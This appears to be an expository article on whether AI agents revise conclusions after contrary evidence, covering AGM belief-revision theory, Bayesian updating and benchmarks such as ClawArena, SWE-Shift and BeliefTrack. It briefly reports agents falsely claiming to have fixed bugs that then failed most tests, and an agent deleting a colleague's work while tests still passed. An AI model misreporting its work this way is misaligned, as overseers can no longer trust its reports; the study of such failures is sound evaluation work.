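# Whether AI agents revise their conclusions when contrary evidence arrives, and how to measure it

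## What it means to revise a conclusion

Belief revision is the process of taking in new information and giving up the earlier conclusions that it contradicts. It became a research subject of its own in the mid-1980s, when computer scientists' work on updating databases came together with philosophers' work on when it is rational to change one's mind. Belief revision is now also a question for AI agents, meaning language models that work in steps, using tools, files or messages and reading the results. An agent often settles on an answer early in a task, and some of what it reads later may count against that answer.

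In one case from ClawArena, a benchmark of simulated workplace tasks, an agent concludes from a direct message that an outage lasted four minutes, and a monitoring log then shows 47. The agent revises its conclusion if it replaces the figure, reports an outage of 47 minutes and notes that the message was wrong. If it instead keeps "the outage lasted four minutes" in its report and adds further down that the log shows 47, it is only accumulating information. A grader who only looks for the number 47 would pass this second report, even though the four-minute claim still stands, along with anything the agent worked out from it, such as whether the company owes its customers a refund.

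### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard vocabulary for this difference comes from AGM theory, named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. Their 1985 paper, *On the logic of theory change*, examines how to remove a claim from a theory, or add one, without wrecking the rest. AGM represents what someone believes as a set of sentences, K, that contains all of its logical consequences, Cn(K), so K = Cn(K). Nobody draws every consequence of what they think. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the philosopher Isaac Levi therefore read K as the sentences a person is committed to believing.

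Three operations change K. In the formulas, p is a sentence and ¬p is its negation.

- Expansion adds p and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, together with enough other sentences that p no longer follows from the remainder. It adds nothing.
- Revision, K ∗ p, adds p and removes whatever stands in the way of a consistent result.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two operations:

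K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To revise a conclusion, an agent first gives up the negation of the new claim (contraction), then adds the claim (expansion). Let p be "the outage lasted 47 minutes". An agent that believes the outage lasted four minutes is committed to ¬p, since one outage cannot have lasted both times. It withdraws the four-minute figure, which briefly leaves it with no view on the duration, and then adds the 47-minute figure. An agent that stops after the withdrawal and reports that the sources disagree has only contracted, which is reasonable when neither source is clearly better. An agent that adds the 47-minute figure without withdrawing the four-minute one has only expanded.

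In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so that last agent would be committed to every claim. Real reasoners often hold conflicting claims without going on to believe everything. Logicians model this with a belief base, a list of basic beliefs that leaves out their consequences. On a belief base, the two steps of the Levi identity can also run in the opposite order, so that the reasoner adds p first and then removes ¬p. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this external revision. Between the two steps the reasoner holds both claims, so an agent that lists both figures may be halfway through a revision. A test that records a single answer cannot show whether the agent was still revising or had finished.

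A textbook example about a bird shows why the removal step is the hard one. Suppose the basic beliefs are these:

- b: Tweety is a bird.
- b → f: if Tweety is a bird, she flies.
- b → w: if Tweety is a bird, she has wings.
- p → b: if Tweety is a penguin, she is a bird.
- p → ¬f: if Tweety is a penguin, she does not fly.

It follows that Tweety flies, and hence that she is not a penguin, even if no one has considered the question. Suppose we then learn that she is a penguin (p). Plain expansion, which just adds p to the list, would imply that Tweety both flies and does not fly. Revision has to remove ¬p first, and the AGM method does this by finding the largest parts of the list from which ¬p does not follow. There are three, and each is logically consistent once p is added. Dropping b → f makes Tweety a winged bird that does not fly. Dropping p → ¬f makes her a flying penguin. Dropping both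 b and p → b makes her a penguin that is not a bird.

Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up. In AGM theory, the choice usually depends on how entrenched each belief is, and the reasoner first gives up those with the least explanatory power and informational value. In this example, the reasoner gives up the claim about this one bird and keeps the knowledge about penguins. If several ways of revising tie for best, the reasoner keeps only the beliefs that all of them preserve.

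The ordering reflects a principle of minimal change, that a reasoner should give up beliefs only when forced to, and then as few as possible. This is why the reasoner still believes Tweety has wings. The AGM postulates, the theory's formal conditions on rational change, only partly enforce this principle. They allow a reasoner to discard its entire old belief set whenever the new sentence contradicts it, keeping only the new sentence and its consequences. An agent that revised this way would lose its beliefs about which customers the outage had hit when it read the log. Some logicians have added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

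Language models have trouble limiting a revision to the cases that the contrary evidence covers. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) gave models examples of a broad arithmetic rule but held back one subtype of cases. The models often extended the rule to that subtype. The researchers then supplied contrary examples for the subtype and repeated the earlier examples alongside them. The models often failed to confine the correction to the subtype and changed predictions that should have stayed the same. This happened both when the researchers retrained the models and when they only put the examples in the prompt, which is closer to the situation of an agent reading files.

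How much an agent should revise depends on which of its other beliefs rested on the one that was contradicted. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will back a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob thinks Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party backs it. When both learn that the party will not back it, Abe still expects her to vote yes, but Bob now expects her to vote no. Before the news, they would have given identical answers about the party and about Ms Smith. In the outage case, the agent should drop its conclusion that no refund is due if it inferred this from the four-minute figure, but keep it if it had found a contract clause that rules out refunds altogether.

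### When the new claim should not win

AGM revision always accepts the new sentence. The postulate that requires this, Success, is the most controversial of the basic postulates. In the outage case, for example, the log may be wrong, because a monitor can keep an alarm open long after the service has come back. In a variant called semi-revision, the reasoner accepts the new sentence only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts, and otherwise keeps those beliefs. An agent can therefore be right to stay with four minutes if it has grounds to distrust the log.

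Both figures may also have been right when somebody wrote them down. The colleague may have sent the message four minutes into an outage that lasted another 43. Logicians reserve the word "updating" for cases where the world has changed, and it follows a different logic from revision. Suppose someone knows that either a book or a magazine is on the table, but not both. If she learns that the book is there, she can conclude that the magazine is not, but if she learns that somebody has just put a book there, she should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there already. A common remedy is to attach a time to each claim. "Down for four minutes as of 9:04" does not have to be retracted when the final figure comes in.

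### Conclusions that hold by default

Classical logic is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from some premises, it still follows after one adds more. Everyday reasoning is non-monotonic, because extra premises can cancel a conclusion. One may infer that Tweety flies from "Tweety is a bird" and "birds usually fly", then have to take the inference back on learning that she is a penguin. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) distinguishes non-monotonic logics, which address when to adopt a tentative conclusion without full proof, from AGM theory, which addresses how to repair a body of beliefs once definite information arrives. An agent needs both, since it adopted the four-minute figure on thin evidence.

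A sensible reasoner who learns that Tweety is a penguin stops concluding that Tweety flies, but still believes that birds usually fly, because they do. Likewise, the agent can go on trusting messages from colleagues in general.

When two defaults conflict, the more specific one usually wins, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) notes that the reliability of the source can also decide, which is probably the more useful rule for an agent when a chat message conflicts with a monitoring log. Sometimes nothing settles the conflict. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and most Quakers are pacifists while most Republicans are not, so a cautious reasoner would not conclude either that he was a pacifist or that he wasn't.

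A reasoner may also take back a conclusion without new evidence, because it notices a conflict in material it already had. An agent that changes its answer after rereading its files may have found such a conflict rather than wavered.

### Degrees of belief

In AGM theory a sentence is either in the set or out of it. Evidence is seldom that clean, and Bayesian epistemology works instead with degrees of belief between 0 and 1. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E:

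P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of H before the evidence, P(E | H) is the probability of seeing that evidence if H is true, and P(E) is the probability of seeing it at all. The odds form is easier to calculate by hand. The odds of H are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) shows that the new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | ¬H).

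Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent has only the colleague's message to go on and puts the probability that the outage was short at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A log entry of 47 minutes would appear in 90% of long outages and, because alarms sometimes stay open by mistake, in 5% of short ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.90, or 1/18. The odds of a short outage drop to 4/18 and the probability to about 18%, so the agent should change its answer.

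Now suppose the agent had also read payment records and server data that showed the service back after four minutes, so that H stood at 99%, or 99 to 1. The same log multiplies the odds by the same 1/18, which leaves 5.5 to 1, or about 85%. A reasoner should match its confidence to the total evidence, not just the latest item, so four minutes is still the best answer, but confidence should fall from 99% to 85%. An agent that stayed at 99% would have ignored the log, yet it would give the same answer as one that weighed the log properly.

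Bayesian reasoning has its own form of minimal change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a procedure in which the reasoner assigns zero probability to every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales up the others by a common factor. If one surviving possibility was twice as likely as another, it still is. However, a hypothesis with probability 1 stays at 1 whatever the evidence, so an agent that treats its first account as certain cannot revise it by Bayesian updating.

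### What "belief" means for a language model

Applying any of this to an agent requires defining its beliefs. For testing, it is enough to define a belief by behaviour, as what the agent treats as true, judging by its answers, stated confidence or actions. This definition makes no claim about inner experience. An agent's answers, stated confidence and actions can disagree, as they can in people. For example, someone who hates the anxiety of gambling may turn down a small bet on something she is almost sure of.

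Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, measured such disagreement in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model. The model moved through a grid drawn in text, where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to pick a move, to see which one it favoured at that point. In separate runs from the same points, they asked it factual questions about the grid. The favoured move changed 682 times in the reasoning they examined. At least one of the model's six answers about the current state of the grid switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases, about 2%. In three failures the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and walked into it anyway.

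Marking answers right or wrong is a coarse measure, because a model can become less sure about a wall without changing its answer. The model could also see the whole grid throughout, so it never received contrary evidence. The result shows that a model's reports can disagree with its moves, but not how often this happens when an agent reads a surprising log.

In a further experiment, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning asserting that its second-choice move was correct. The sentence contained no information about the grid. The model switched every time when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. A neutral sentence changed the choice in 9.6% of cases. A test that counted any switch after new text as a revision would have recorded many revisions here.

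Reading the model's internal activations does not solve the problem. The researchers could decode facts about the grid from them, but this shows only that the activations contain the information. When the researchers pushed the activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a push in a random direction.

Wu (2026) raises a philosophical version of the same worry in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*. Drawing on David Hume, Wu argues that a correct probability or a successful response does not by itself establish belief, because one can use a claim inside a supposition without endorsing it. If a manager writes "assume the log is right and work out the refund", the agent should calculate with 47 minutes, but doing so does not mean it has abandoned its own conclusion. For Hume, believing an idea differs from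 supposing it in how firmly and steadily one holds it, and in how it influences what one goes on to think and do.

Even if we set aside what Hume says about feeling, we can test for steadiness and influence. On the behavioural definition, a changed answer is a changed belief if it meets four conditions. First, the agent must have treated the old claim as true, by asserting it or acting on it, because otherwise it had nothing to revise. Second, the change must depend on the content of the evidence, so that the same agent keeps its answer when it gets an irrelevant file or a log that confirms the four minutes. Third, the new claim must affect the rest of the agent's work. The agent changes its stated confidence, uses 47 minutes in the refund calculation, gives the same answer to a reworded question, and drops conclusions that rested only on the old figure while keeping unrelated ones. Fourth,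 the change must last, so that the agent still uses 47 minutes several steps later, when nobody is asking about the log.

An explicit "I was wrong about the four minutes" is useful to whoever reads the report, but it does not replace any of these checks, because the agent can still send the customers a notice with the old figure.

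## ClawArena: workplace scenarios with staged updates

In ClawArena, the source of the outage example, an agent works as an office assistant. It reads chat histories and files, answers questions and writes documents. After it has answered questions on this initial evidence, it receives new messages and files in staged updates, and some of these contradict the old ones.

The first version of ClawArena had 64 scenarios. The revised version has 12, in fields such as retail analytics, healthcare, information security and HR, according to aiming-lab's *ClawArena* page on GitHub. Each scenario runs for 24 to 30 rounds. A round is one question or task, which may take the agent anywhere from one step to several dozen. Of the 337 rounds in total, 45 bring new evidence. The designers tested 18 language models and five agent frameworks. A framework is the software around a model that gives it tools,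 stores its memory and decides what it reads at each step.

### From a hidden truth to conflicting files

The designers first write a timeline of what happened and who knew about each event at the time. The agent never sees this timeline. For each character, the designers also compare the facts with what that person says in public and in private. They then decide where evidence of each event will appear. One event may appear in an official file, another only in a private message, and some stay hidden until a later update. No single source contains the whole truth, but every key judgement has evidence in at least two independent sources. Other files look relevant but don't help resolve any of these judgements.

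In the early rounds, the available evidence supports a plausible but incomplete account. An agent that has only the colleague's message should answer that the outage lasted four minutes, or at least that the colleague reported four minutes. The designers intend this, and their template includes a reason why each misleading statement would seem sensible when it appears. A later update adds the monitoring log, and the answer that was right a few rounds earlier is now wrong.

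For each misleading statement, the designers record its exact wording, the chat it appears in, why it misleads, and its reversal trigger, the later evidence that should undo it. They call these statements the agent's historical biases, and they script all of the old chats, including the agent's replies. A model can therefore begin a scenario with a conclusion in its chat history that it never reached. Suppose the scripted assistant wrote that the outage lasted four minutes, and the model answers "47" the first time anyone asks. That answer corrects the record, but it doesn't necessarily show that the model revised a conclusion, since it may never have accepted the four minutes.

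A table called the reversal matrix lists the answers that must change. Each row gives an earlier round and a later one, what changed between them, and why the earlier answer no longer holds. For example, a row for the outage might pair a question in round 3 about how long it lasted with a similar question in round 9, after the log has arrived. The matrix is probably the most useful part of the design for studying revision, because it specifies in advance where an agent should change its answer.

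Each scenario also includes four apparent contradictions between sources, exactly one of which isn't a real conflict. For example, two files might give the same moment in different time zones. An agent that treats every discrepancy as a contradiction gets this case wrong. On one question from the first version, the two best configurations both scored 0.833, but one had missed a real conflict and the other had reported one that didn't exist. These false contradictions are useful for detecting unwarranted changes in an agent's conclusions, but the benchmark has only 12 of them, one per scenario.

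The agent has standing instructions to attribute claims cautiously and to put evidence first, so an agent without them might score worse.

### Marking a revision

The first version had a rule for scoring revision directly when an update invalidated a previously correct answer. The agent earned one point for "an explicit revision that cites the new evidence and changes the conclusion", half a point for acknowledging the new evidence without clearly changing its answer, and nothing for continuing to rely on the old claim. The average score over all such cases gives a revision rate.

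The rule separates revision from accumulation in a single case, but averaging the scores can obscure the difference. Over ten updates, an agent that acknowledges the new evidence every time but never clearly changes an answer gets half a point each time, for an average of 0.5. An agent that revises properly five times and ignores the evidence five times also averages 0.5.

The rule also doesn't make clear how to score silent recovery, in which the agent gives the right new answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Because the rule scores each conclusion separately, an agent could earn the full point for reporting 47 minutes even if its refund calculation still used four minutes.

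Neither the main results of the revised version nor the public leaderboard includes a revision rate. Both report how many rounds an agent got right and how its successes and failures were spread out. Anyone with the round-by-round records could still calculate a revision rate using the reversal matrix, but would need to correct for agents that change their answers too readily.

### Exact matching

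aiming-lab uses two kinds of round. In 95 of them, the agent selects statements from a list, and in the other 242 it does some work in its files and a program checks the result.

The lists have between five and ten statements, of which at least two are correct. In the revised version, the agent passes only if it picks exactly the right set. The first version's comparison of frameworks gave partial credit instead:

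score = 1 − (fp + fn) / n

Here n is the number of statements on the list, fp is the number the agent wrongly selected, and fn is the number it wrongly left out.

An invented list of statements about the outage illustrates what each method can detect. The statements are (A) the outage lasted 47 minutes, (B) it lasted four minutes, (C) the colleague's message was wrong, and (D) a refund is due. The correct set is A, C and D.

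| Selection | What the agent has done | Exact match | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, D | Revised the conclusion and its consequence | 1 | 1 |
| A, B, C, D | Added the new figure and kept the old one | 0 | 0.75 |
| A, C | Revised the figure but left out the refund | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | Kept the old figure | 0 | 0 |

The last three agents all fail under exact matching. This has the advantage of catching the agent that accumulates, but it doesn't distinguish that agent from the one that revised correctly but overlooked a consequence. Partial credit separates the agent that ignored the log from these two, but still gives them both the same mark.

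Partial credit rewards an agent for selecting every statement, so ClawArena had good reason to abandon it. The average question in the revised version has 6.38 statements, of which 4.46 are correct, so an agent that selected them all, the extreme case of accumulation, would earn about 0.70. A better remedy would be to publish the two kinds of error separately. ClawArena already records precision (the share of the selected statements that are correct) and recall (the share of the correct statements that the agent selected) for each round, but neither counts towards a reported score. Low precision after an update would suggest that the agent was still endorsing statements it should have dropped, and low recall would suggest that it was leaving out correct ones.

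In several of the published error cases, models missed a relevant fact. In a scenario about a data breach at a company called NexaFlow, GPT-5.1 picked up five other facts from the logs but left out the confirmation that the breach covered 2,340 records. It failed the question in both frameworks that ran it. In a research-integrity scenario, most of the eight models in the case study missed one statement about pre-registration with the ethics board in two rounds. Those rounds tested whether an authority's word would sway the agents, and all eight correctly rejected the plainly false statements about endorsing the complaint and recommending a retraction. The low scores there came from overlooking a detail, though they could easily be mistaken for deference to authority or a refusal to revise.

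The file checks have a different weakness, because whether they catch a report that accumulates conflicting claims depends on how each check is written. A program that only looks for a particular entry would pass such a report, while one that compares the times in two documents could catch the conflict. A score for all 242 rounds averages over these differences.

Agents can also fail these checks for reasons unrelated to belief. In a wrongful-termination scenario, GPT-5.1 failed two rounds because it left the date out of a filename. All eight models failed three tasks in the NexaFlow scenario because the output had to meet several formatting rules at once, such as time zones on every timestamp and priority labels from a fixed list. But file checks can expose a false report of success. In one bug-fixing task from the first version, agents running GPT-5.1 said they had fixed the bugs and then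 failed between 39 and 47 of 49 tests.

### Completion and consistency

The main metric is the Composite Reliability Score (CRS), which gives equal weight to how often an agent passes and how its passes and failures cluster. Let N be the number of rounds in a scenario, of which the agent passes S and fails S_f. Let k be the number of unbroken runs of passes and k_f the number of unbroken runs of failures.

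- Task completion rate: TCR = S / N
- Success cohesion: SC = (S − k) / (N − 1)
- Failure dispersion: FD = 1 − (S_f − k_f) / (N − 1)
- Robustness = SC × FD
- CRS = (TCR + Robustness) / 2

Long runs of passes raise success cohesion, while long runs of failures lower failure dispersion. ClawArena multiplies the two so that a low value for either lowers the robustness term, then averages the scores across scenarios.

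They illustrate the formulas with two five-round sequences, in which 1 is a pass and 0 a failure. The agent passes 60% of the rounds in each. In the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the three passes are in separate runs, as are the two failures, so SC = (3 − 3)/4 = 0 and FD = 1 − (2 − 2)/4 = 1. Robustness is 0, and CRS = (0.6 + 0)/2 = 0.30. In the sequence 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, the passes form one run and the failures another, so SC = (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5 and FD = 1 − (2 − 1)/4 = 0.75. Robustness is 0.375, and CRS = (0.6 + 0.375)/2, or about 0.488.

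Now suppose that contradicting evidence arrives just before round 4. The agent with the higher score was right until then and wrong in both later rounds, which is consistent with a failure to revise. The other agent got round 4 wrong but round 5 right. It scores lower because the score gives more credit for unbroken runs of correct answers, wherever in the scenario they occur.

Reversing a sequence doesn't change its score either.

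| Sequence | TCR | SC | FD | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.488 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.488 |

An agent that starts out wrong and then corrects itself for good scores 0.488, the same as an agent that starts out right but is wrong from the time the new evidence arrives. To tell them apart, you need to know when the update came and which answers it affected.

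The completion rate alone is also a poor measure of revision. Only 13.4% of the rounds release new evidence, so an agent could fail all of them and still score about 87% by passing the rest, which is higher than any model on the leaderboard. An agent that never revised would score lower than this, because an update also changes the right answer to some later questions, but the completion rate doesn't show how many.

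### What the scores say about models and frameworks

Across the 18 models, the best and worst scores were 29 points apart. With the model fixed at GPT-5.1, changing the framework moved the score by up to 24 points. In the first version, which compared fewer models, these ranges were 15.4 and 9.2 points.

By June 2026, aiming-lab's leaderboard had grown to 20 models. Claude Fable 5 led with a completion rate of 79.02% and a CRS of 70.05, and GLM-4.7-Flash came last with 54.10% and 38.82. The consistency terms affect the order. GPT-5.1 ranked above Claude Sonnet 4.6 despite completing fewer of its rounds (70.33% versus 73.36%), because its successes came in longer runs.

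The scores are only weak evidence that the choice of model matters a little more than the choice of framework. There were 18 models and five frameworks, and a range tends to widen as more items are added. The leaderboard also runs Anthropic's models in the Claude Code framework and all the others in OpenClaw. If a framework can shift a score by 24 points, some of the gap between, say, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 may come from their frameworks.

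The frameworks differ in ways that could affect revision. Claude Code keeps its material in one long context window, the text a model can read at once. NanoBot, a smaller framework, keeps a memory file and a history file. MetaClaw draws lessons from an agent's past failures and adds the relevant ones to its instructions, which the designers found reliably improved scores. An agent that works from a stored summary might find "four minutes" there without the message it came from, and would then have less reason to doubt it.

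On one belief-revision question from the first version, GPT-5.1 gave the same wrong set of five statements in three frameworks. It avoided the error in Claude Code, which quotes the source text word for word before reasoning about it. The designers attribute the shared error to anchoring on an early narrative, but the model may equally have misread the same statement three times, and one question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Quoting the source is a sensible precaution in either case.

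### Which updates cause trouble

ClawArena found that the difficulty of revising depends on how updates are designed rather than how many there are. Failures cluster on updates that force the agent to reinterpret what it has already read. In one scenario from the first version, where updates directly targeted earlier conclusions, every configuration lost between 0.28 and 0.36 points after the first update. Across 12 scenarios with more varied updates, Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed by only 1.7% overall.

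This is plausible because unrelated facts require only expansion, however many arrive. In the outage case, a single log entry could overturn the four-minute figure even if ten more customer complaints had left it unchanged.

However, the two results come from different experiments. The first used one scenario, compared frameworks and gave partial credit, while the second used 12 scenarios, compared models and required exact matches. The revised benchmark also can't show much about the effect of the number of updates, because that number barely varies. Every scenario has three or four rounds with updates, and between five and 11 separate update events. The hardest scenario in the first version had six updates in 12 rounds, and every model answered fewer than 30% of its questions exactly right. Those updates may have been unusually demanding, or their number may have mattered. A fair test would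 put the same contradiction into otherwise identical scenarios and vary the number of harmless updates around it.

An update can mislead even an agent that reads it. In a case about graphics-card fraud, the agent learned of a partial refund of 32,000 yuan, and four models treated it as repayment of the full price.

With an invented price of 40,000 yuan, the buyer's loss before the refund is the full 40,000. Evidence of the refund contradicts the claim that no money has come back, so the agent should withdraw that claim and lower the loss to 8,000 yuan. But the evidence doesn't contradict the claim that the buyer is still out of pocket, so an agent that records full restitution has wrongly dropped that claim.

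In this case the agent overcorrects. An agent that ignored the refund would still claim a loss of 40,000 yuan, and one that only accumulated evidence would list the refund but keep that total. An agent that made the four models' mistake would claim no loss at all. Exact matching would mark all three answers wrong. A revision rate that counted any changed answer after an update would count even the worst overcorrection as a success. Proper grading requires checking which claims the agent withdrew as well as whether it mentioned the refund.

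In the same scenario, two other models failed some questions because they didn't follow the answer format, so the scoring program couldn't extract a selection. These failures are isolated and don't accumulate over successive updates, but they lower the scores just as a wrong belief would.

### When updates only add material

aiming-lab describes a dynamic update as one in which the environment "is overwritten between user turns". The construction templates are more limited. They allow two actions, creating a new file or chat and appending to an existing one. A tally of 25 file operations in the revised version has 14 that append and 11 that create. None deletes or replaces anything. The tally may be incomplete, since the number of files touched by updates in the individual scenarios adds up to 107, but the templates offer no third action.

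The old claim therefore stays in the chat, where the agent can still read "four minutes" after the log arrives. This is realistic for messages, which people seldom delete, and it makes the agent decide which source to trust. But ClawArena's updates don't test whether an agent notices that a figure has changed inside a file it has already read. If somebody corrected a spreadsheet in place, the old value would remain only in the agent's memory and its own documents, and an agent that didn't reread the file would go on using it.

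They also never require the agent to clean up somebody else's stale entry. *ClawForge* (Lai, Xia and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping group of researchers, does test this. Agents use a command line to work on task lists, calendars and messages that already contain mistakes. In one task, the notes for a software release in Seattle include an outdated next step. The agent passes only if it retires the old step, creates the right one, and adds a matching calendar event.

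The best of seven models passed about 17% of these replacement tasks, and several passed none. The same models scored 95% to 100% on tasks that required them to avoid creating a duplicate, so they were not generally careless about existing entries. Many agents identified the stale step and tried to replace it but did not finish.

That result is good evidence that agents can recognise an outdated entry without removing it, but it is weaker evidence about what they believe. In the Seattle task, the agent is told explicitly that something may be stale, and it had no part in creating the mistake. An agent can also fail by forgetting the calendar event. Lai and colleagues do add a way to check whether agents remove outdated information, which ClawArena could borrow by asking agents to correct a report that still contains the four-minute figure.

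ClawArena also lacks a comparison run without the update. If an agent passes round 8 and fails round 9, the new evidence may have caused the failure, or round 9 may have been too hard for it anyway. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) solved this problem for coding agents. The researchers save everything partway through a programming task and have the agent continue twice from that point, once with nothing changed and once with a change to something relevant to the task, such as a requirement, a colleague's code or the validity of an earlier test result. An agent that succeeds only when nothing changes has shown that it could do the original task from that point.

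Huang and colleagues tested 17 systems on 120 scenarios, introducing the change at nine different points in each. All 17 did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, fell from 67.35% to 24.79%. They also measured how often a system that succeeded without the change still succeeded with it, dividing the weighted number of cases in which both continuations succeeded by the number in which the unchanged one did. The result for GPT-6 Astra was 30.20%, so the change made it fail in about 70% of the cases where it would otherwise have succeeded.

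The group of scenarios closest to ClawArena concerned stale evidence. The agent had an observation of an earlier state of the code and needed to get a current one before editing or declaring the work finished. No system succeeded in both continuations of any of these cases.

The zero for all 17 systems should be interpreted with some caution. A continuation counts as successful only if it passes every applicable check, so an agent might refresh its evidence and still fail for another reason. Many of the changes also occur in the world itself, such as a colleague editing the code, so the agent's earlier belief was true when formed. Logicians would call changing such a belief updating, not revision. The method would be fairly easy to apply to ClawArena by continuing each scenario from the same saved point twice, once with the monitoring log and once with a file unrelated to the outage.

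Revising well also means keeping work that is still valid, and the coding scenarios check for this. In one, a colleague added a feature to the web framework Django while GPT-5.6 Sol was fixing a bug. The agent used the new feature at first, then deleted it while making the repair. All 39 original tests passed, and only the separate check for preserved work detected the deletion.

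## BeliefTrack: tests with an exactly known correct belief

ClawArena's designers had to decide by hand which answers each update should change, but in BeliefTrack a program works this out. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, gave language models puzzles with a fixed list of possible answers and released the evidence a little at a time. After each message, the model lists every answer that the evidence still allows. The program derives the correct list from the puzzle's logic, so the researchers know exactly what the model should believe at every turn.

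The drawback is that the tests are less realistic, since the models have no files to search or documents to write, and all the evidence they need is in one short conversation.

### Rules and circuits

The rule discovery puzzles derive from an experiment the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. He told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing triples of their own. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but only six people were right the first time they announced a rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who got it wrong had mostly proposed triples that fitted their own guess.

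In BeliefTrack, a host gives the model triples, each labeled YES if it fits the hidden rule or NO if it doesn't. The model also gets a list of candidate rules (ten in the published prompt) and must name all those that agree with every label so far. Because the model doesn't choose the triples, its failures can only come from drawing the wrong conclusions from the labels, not from choosing unhelpful tests.

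In circuit diagnosis, the candidates are faults. The published circuit has a battery, a switch and four resistors in two parallel branches, and exactly one of 11 possible faults is present. The evidence consists of instrument readings, such as "no current through R4". The prompt includes a table of the readings each fault would produce, so a model needs no knowledge of electronics.

### How a correction brings hypotheses back

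Suppose there are only three candidate rules, and the host labels the triple (3, 8, 1) YES. Two turns later, the host corrects the label to NO.

| Candidate rule | Does (3, 8, 1) fit it? | After YES | After the correction to NO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending order | No, because 8 is greater than 1 | Out | Back in |
| Sum above 10 | Yes, the sum is 12 | In | Out |
| Range at most 5 | No, the range is 7 | Out | Back in |

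The YES label leaves only the sum rule. The correction removes that rule and restores the other two.

An agent that only adds constraints cannot reach this answer. Write C(e) for the set of candidates that agree with a piece of evidence e. The agent keeps a list L and, with each new item, strikes out whatever disagrees with it:

L_new = L_old ∩ C(e)

Such a list can shrink but never grow. After the YES label, it contains only the sum rule, and the NO label then removes that too. To get the right answer, the agent must withdraw the YES label and check every candidate again, including those it has already rejected. This applies the withdrawal and addition of the Levi identity to the evidence.

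In rule discovery, correcting a label replaces the whole list of correct rules. A candidate stays on the list only if it predicts the given label, so a rule that fit the original YES or NO cannot fit the corrected one. Every rule on the new list is therefore a restored hypothesis, one that the original label had ruled out. Restoration is a good sign of revision because accumulating evidence without retracting any cannot bring back a rejected hypothesis.

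Circuit corrections are less clear-cut, because the new readings may concern other parts of the circuit. In one published template, the first measurement is a voltage across R3, which leaves faults C, D, E, F, G, H and K possible. The host then discards it and reports voltages across R1 and R4, which leave C, D, G, I and J. An agent that added the new readings without dropping the old one would answer C, D and G, wrongly ruling out a short circuit in R3 (fault I) and a break in R4 (fault J).

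The same thing can happen in the outage case. Suppose the agent ruled out a database failure because restarting the database takes at least 20 minutes and the outage supposedly lasted four. If the duration is then corrected to 47 minutes, a database failure becomes possible again. An agent could correct the figure throughout its report without reconsidering the cause.

### Three kinds of failure

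Let S*ₜ be the correct list at turn t and Ŝₜ the model's list. BeliefTrack defines three failures:

- Failed Stay: S*ₜ = S*ₜ₋₁, but Ŝₜ ≠ S*ₜ. The correct list has not changed, and the model's list is wrong.
- Failed Update: S*ₜ ≠ S*ₜ₋₁, but Ŝₜ ≠ S*ₜ. The correct list has changed, and the model's list is wrong.
- Failed Isolation: Ŝₜ = S*ₜ without noise, but Ŝₜ ≠ S*ₜ with noise. An irrelevant remark has turned a right answer into a wrong one.

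BeliefTrack tests each failure with a separate set of conversations. To test for Failed Stay, the host keeps sending evidence after the list has settled, but none of it should change the list. To test for Failed Update, the host corrects an earlier item, and the researchers score the model at that turn. To test for Failed Isolation, the researchers give the model the same evidence with and without remarks that flatter it, claim authority or apply time pressure, such as "I am certain that the correct hypothesis is" followed by a wrong rule.

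The first two names suggest more than the formulas measure. A model that lists the wrong rules early and repeats them unchanged counts as a Failed Stay, even though it has stayed exactly where it was. Likewise, a Failed Update may come from keeping the old list, from adding the new constraint to the old one, or from withdrawing the old label properly and then making a slip in arithmetic. In the example with (3, 8, 1), these mistakes would produce different answers:

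| Answer after the correction | What the agent has probably done | Overlap with the correct list |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Ignored the correction | 0 |
| None | Added NO without withdrawing YES | 0 |
| Sum, ascending, range | Restored the old rules but kept the contradicted one | 0.67 |
| Ascending | Revised but missed a rule | 0.50 |
| Ascending, range | Revised correctly | 1 |

The last column is the number of rules on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Since BeliefTrack stores complete lists, anyone with the records could sort the Failed Updates this way and count how many resulted from accumulation.

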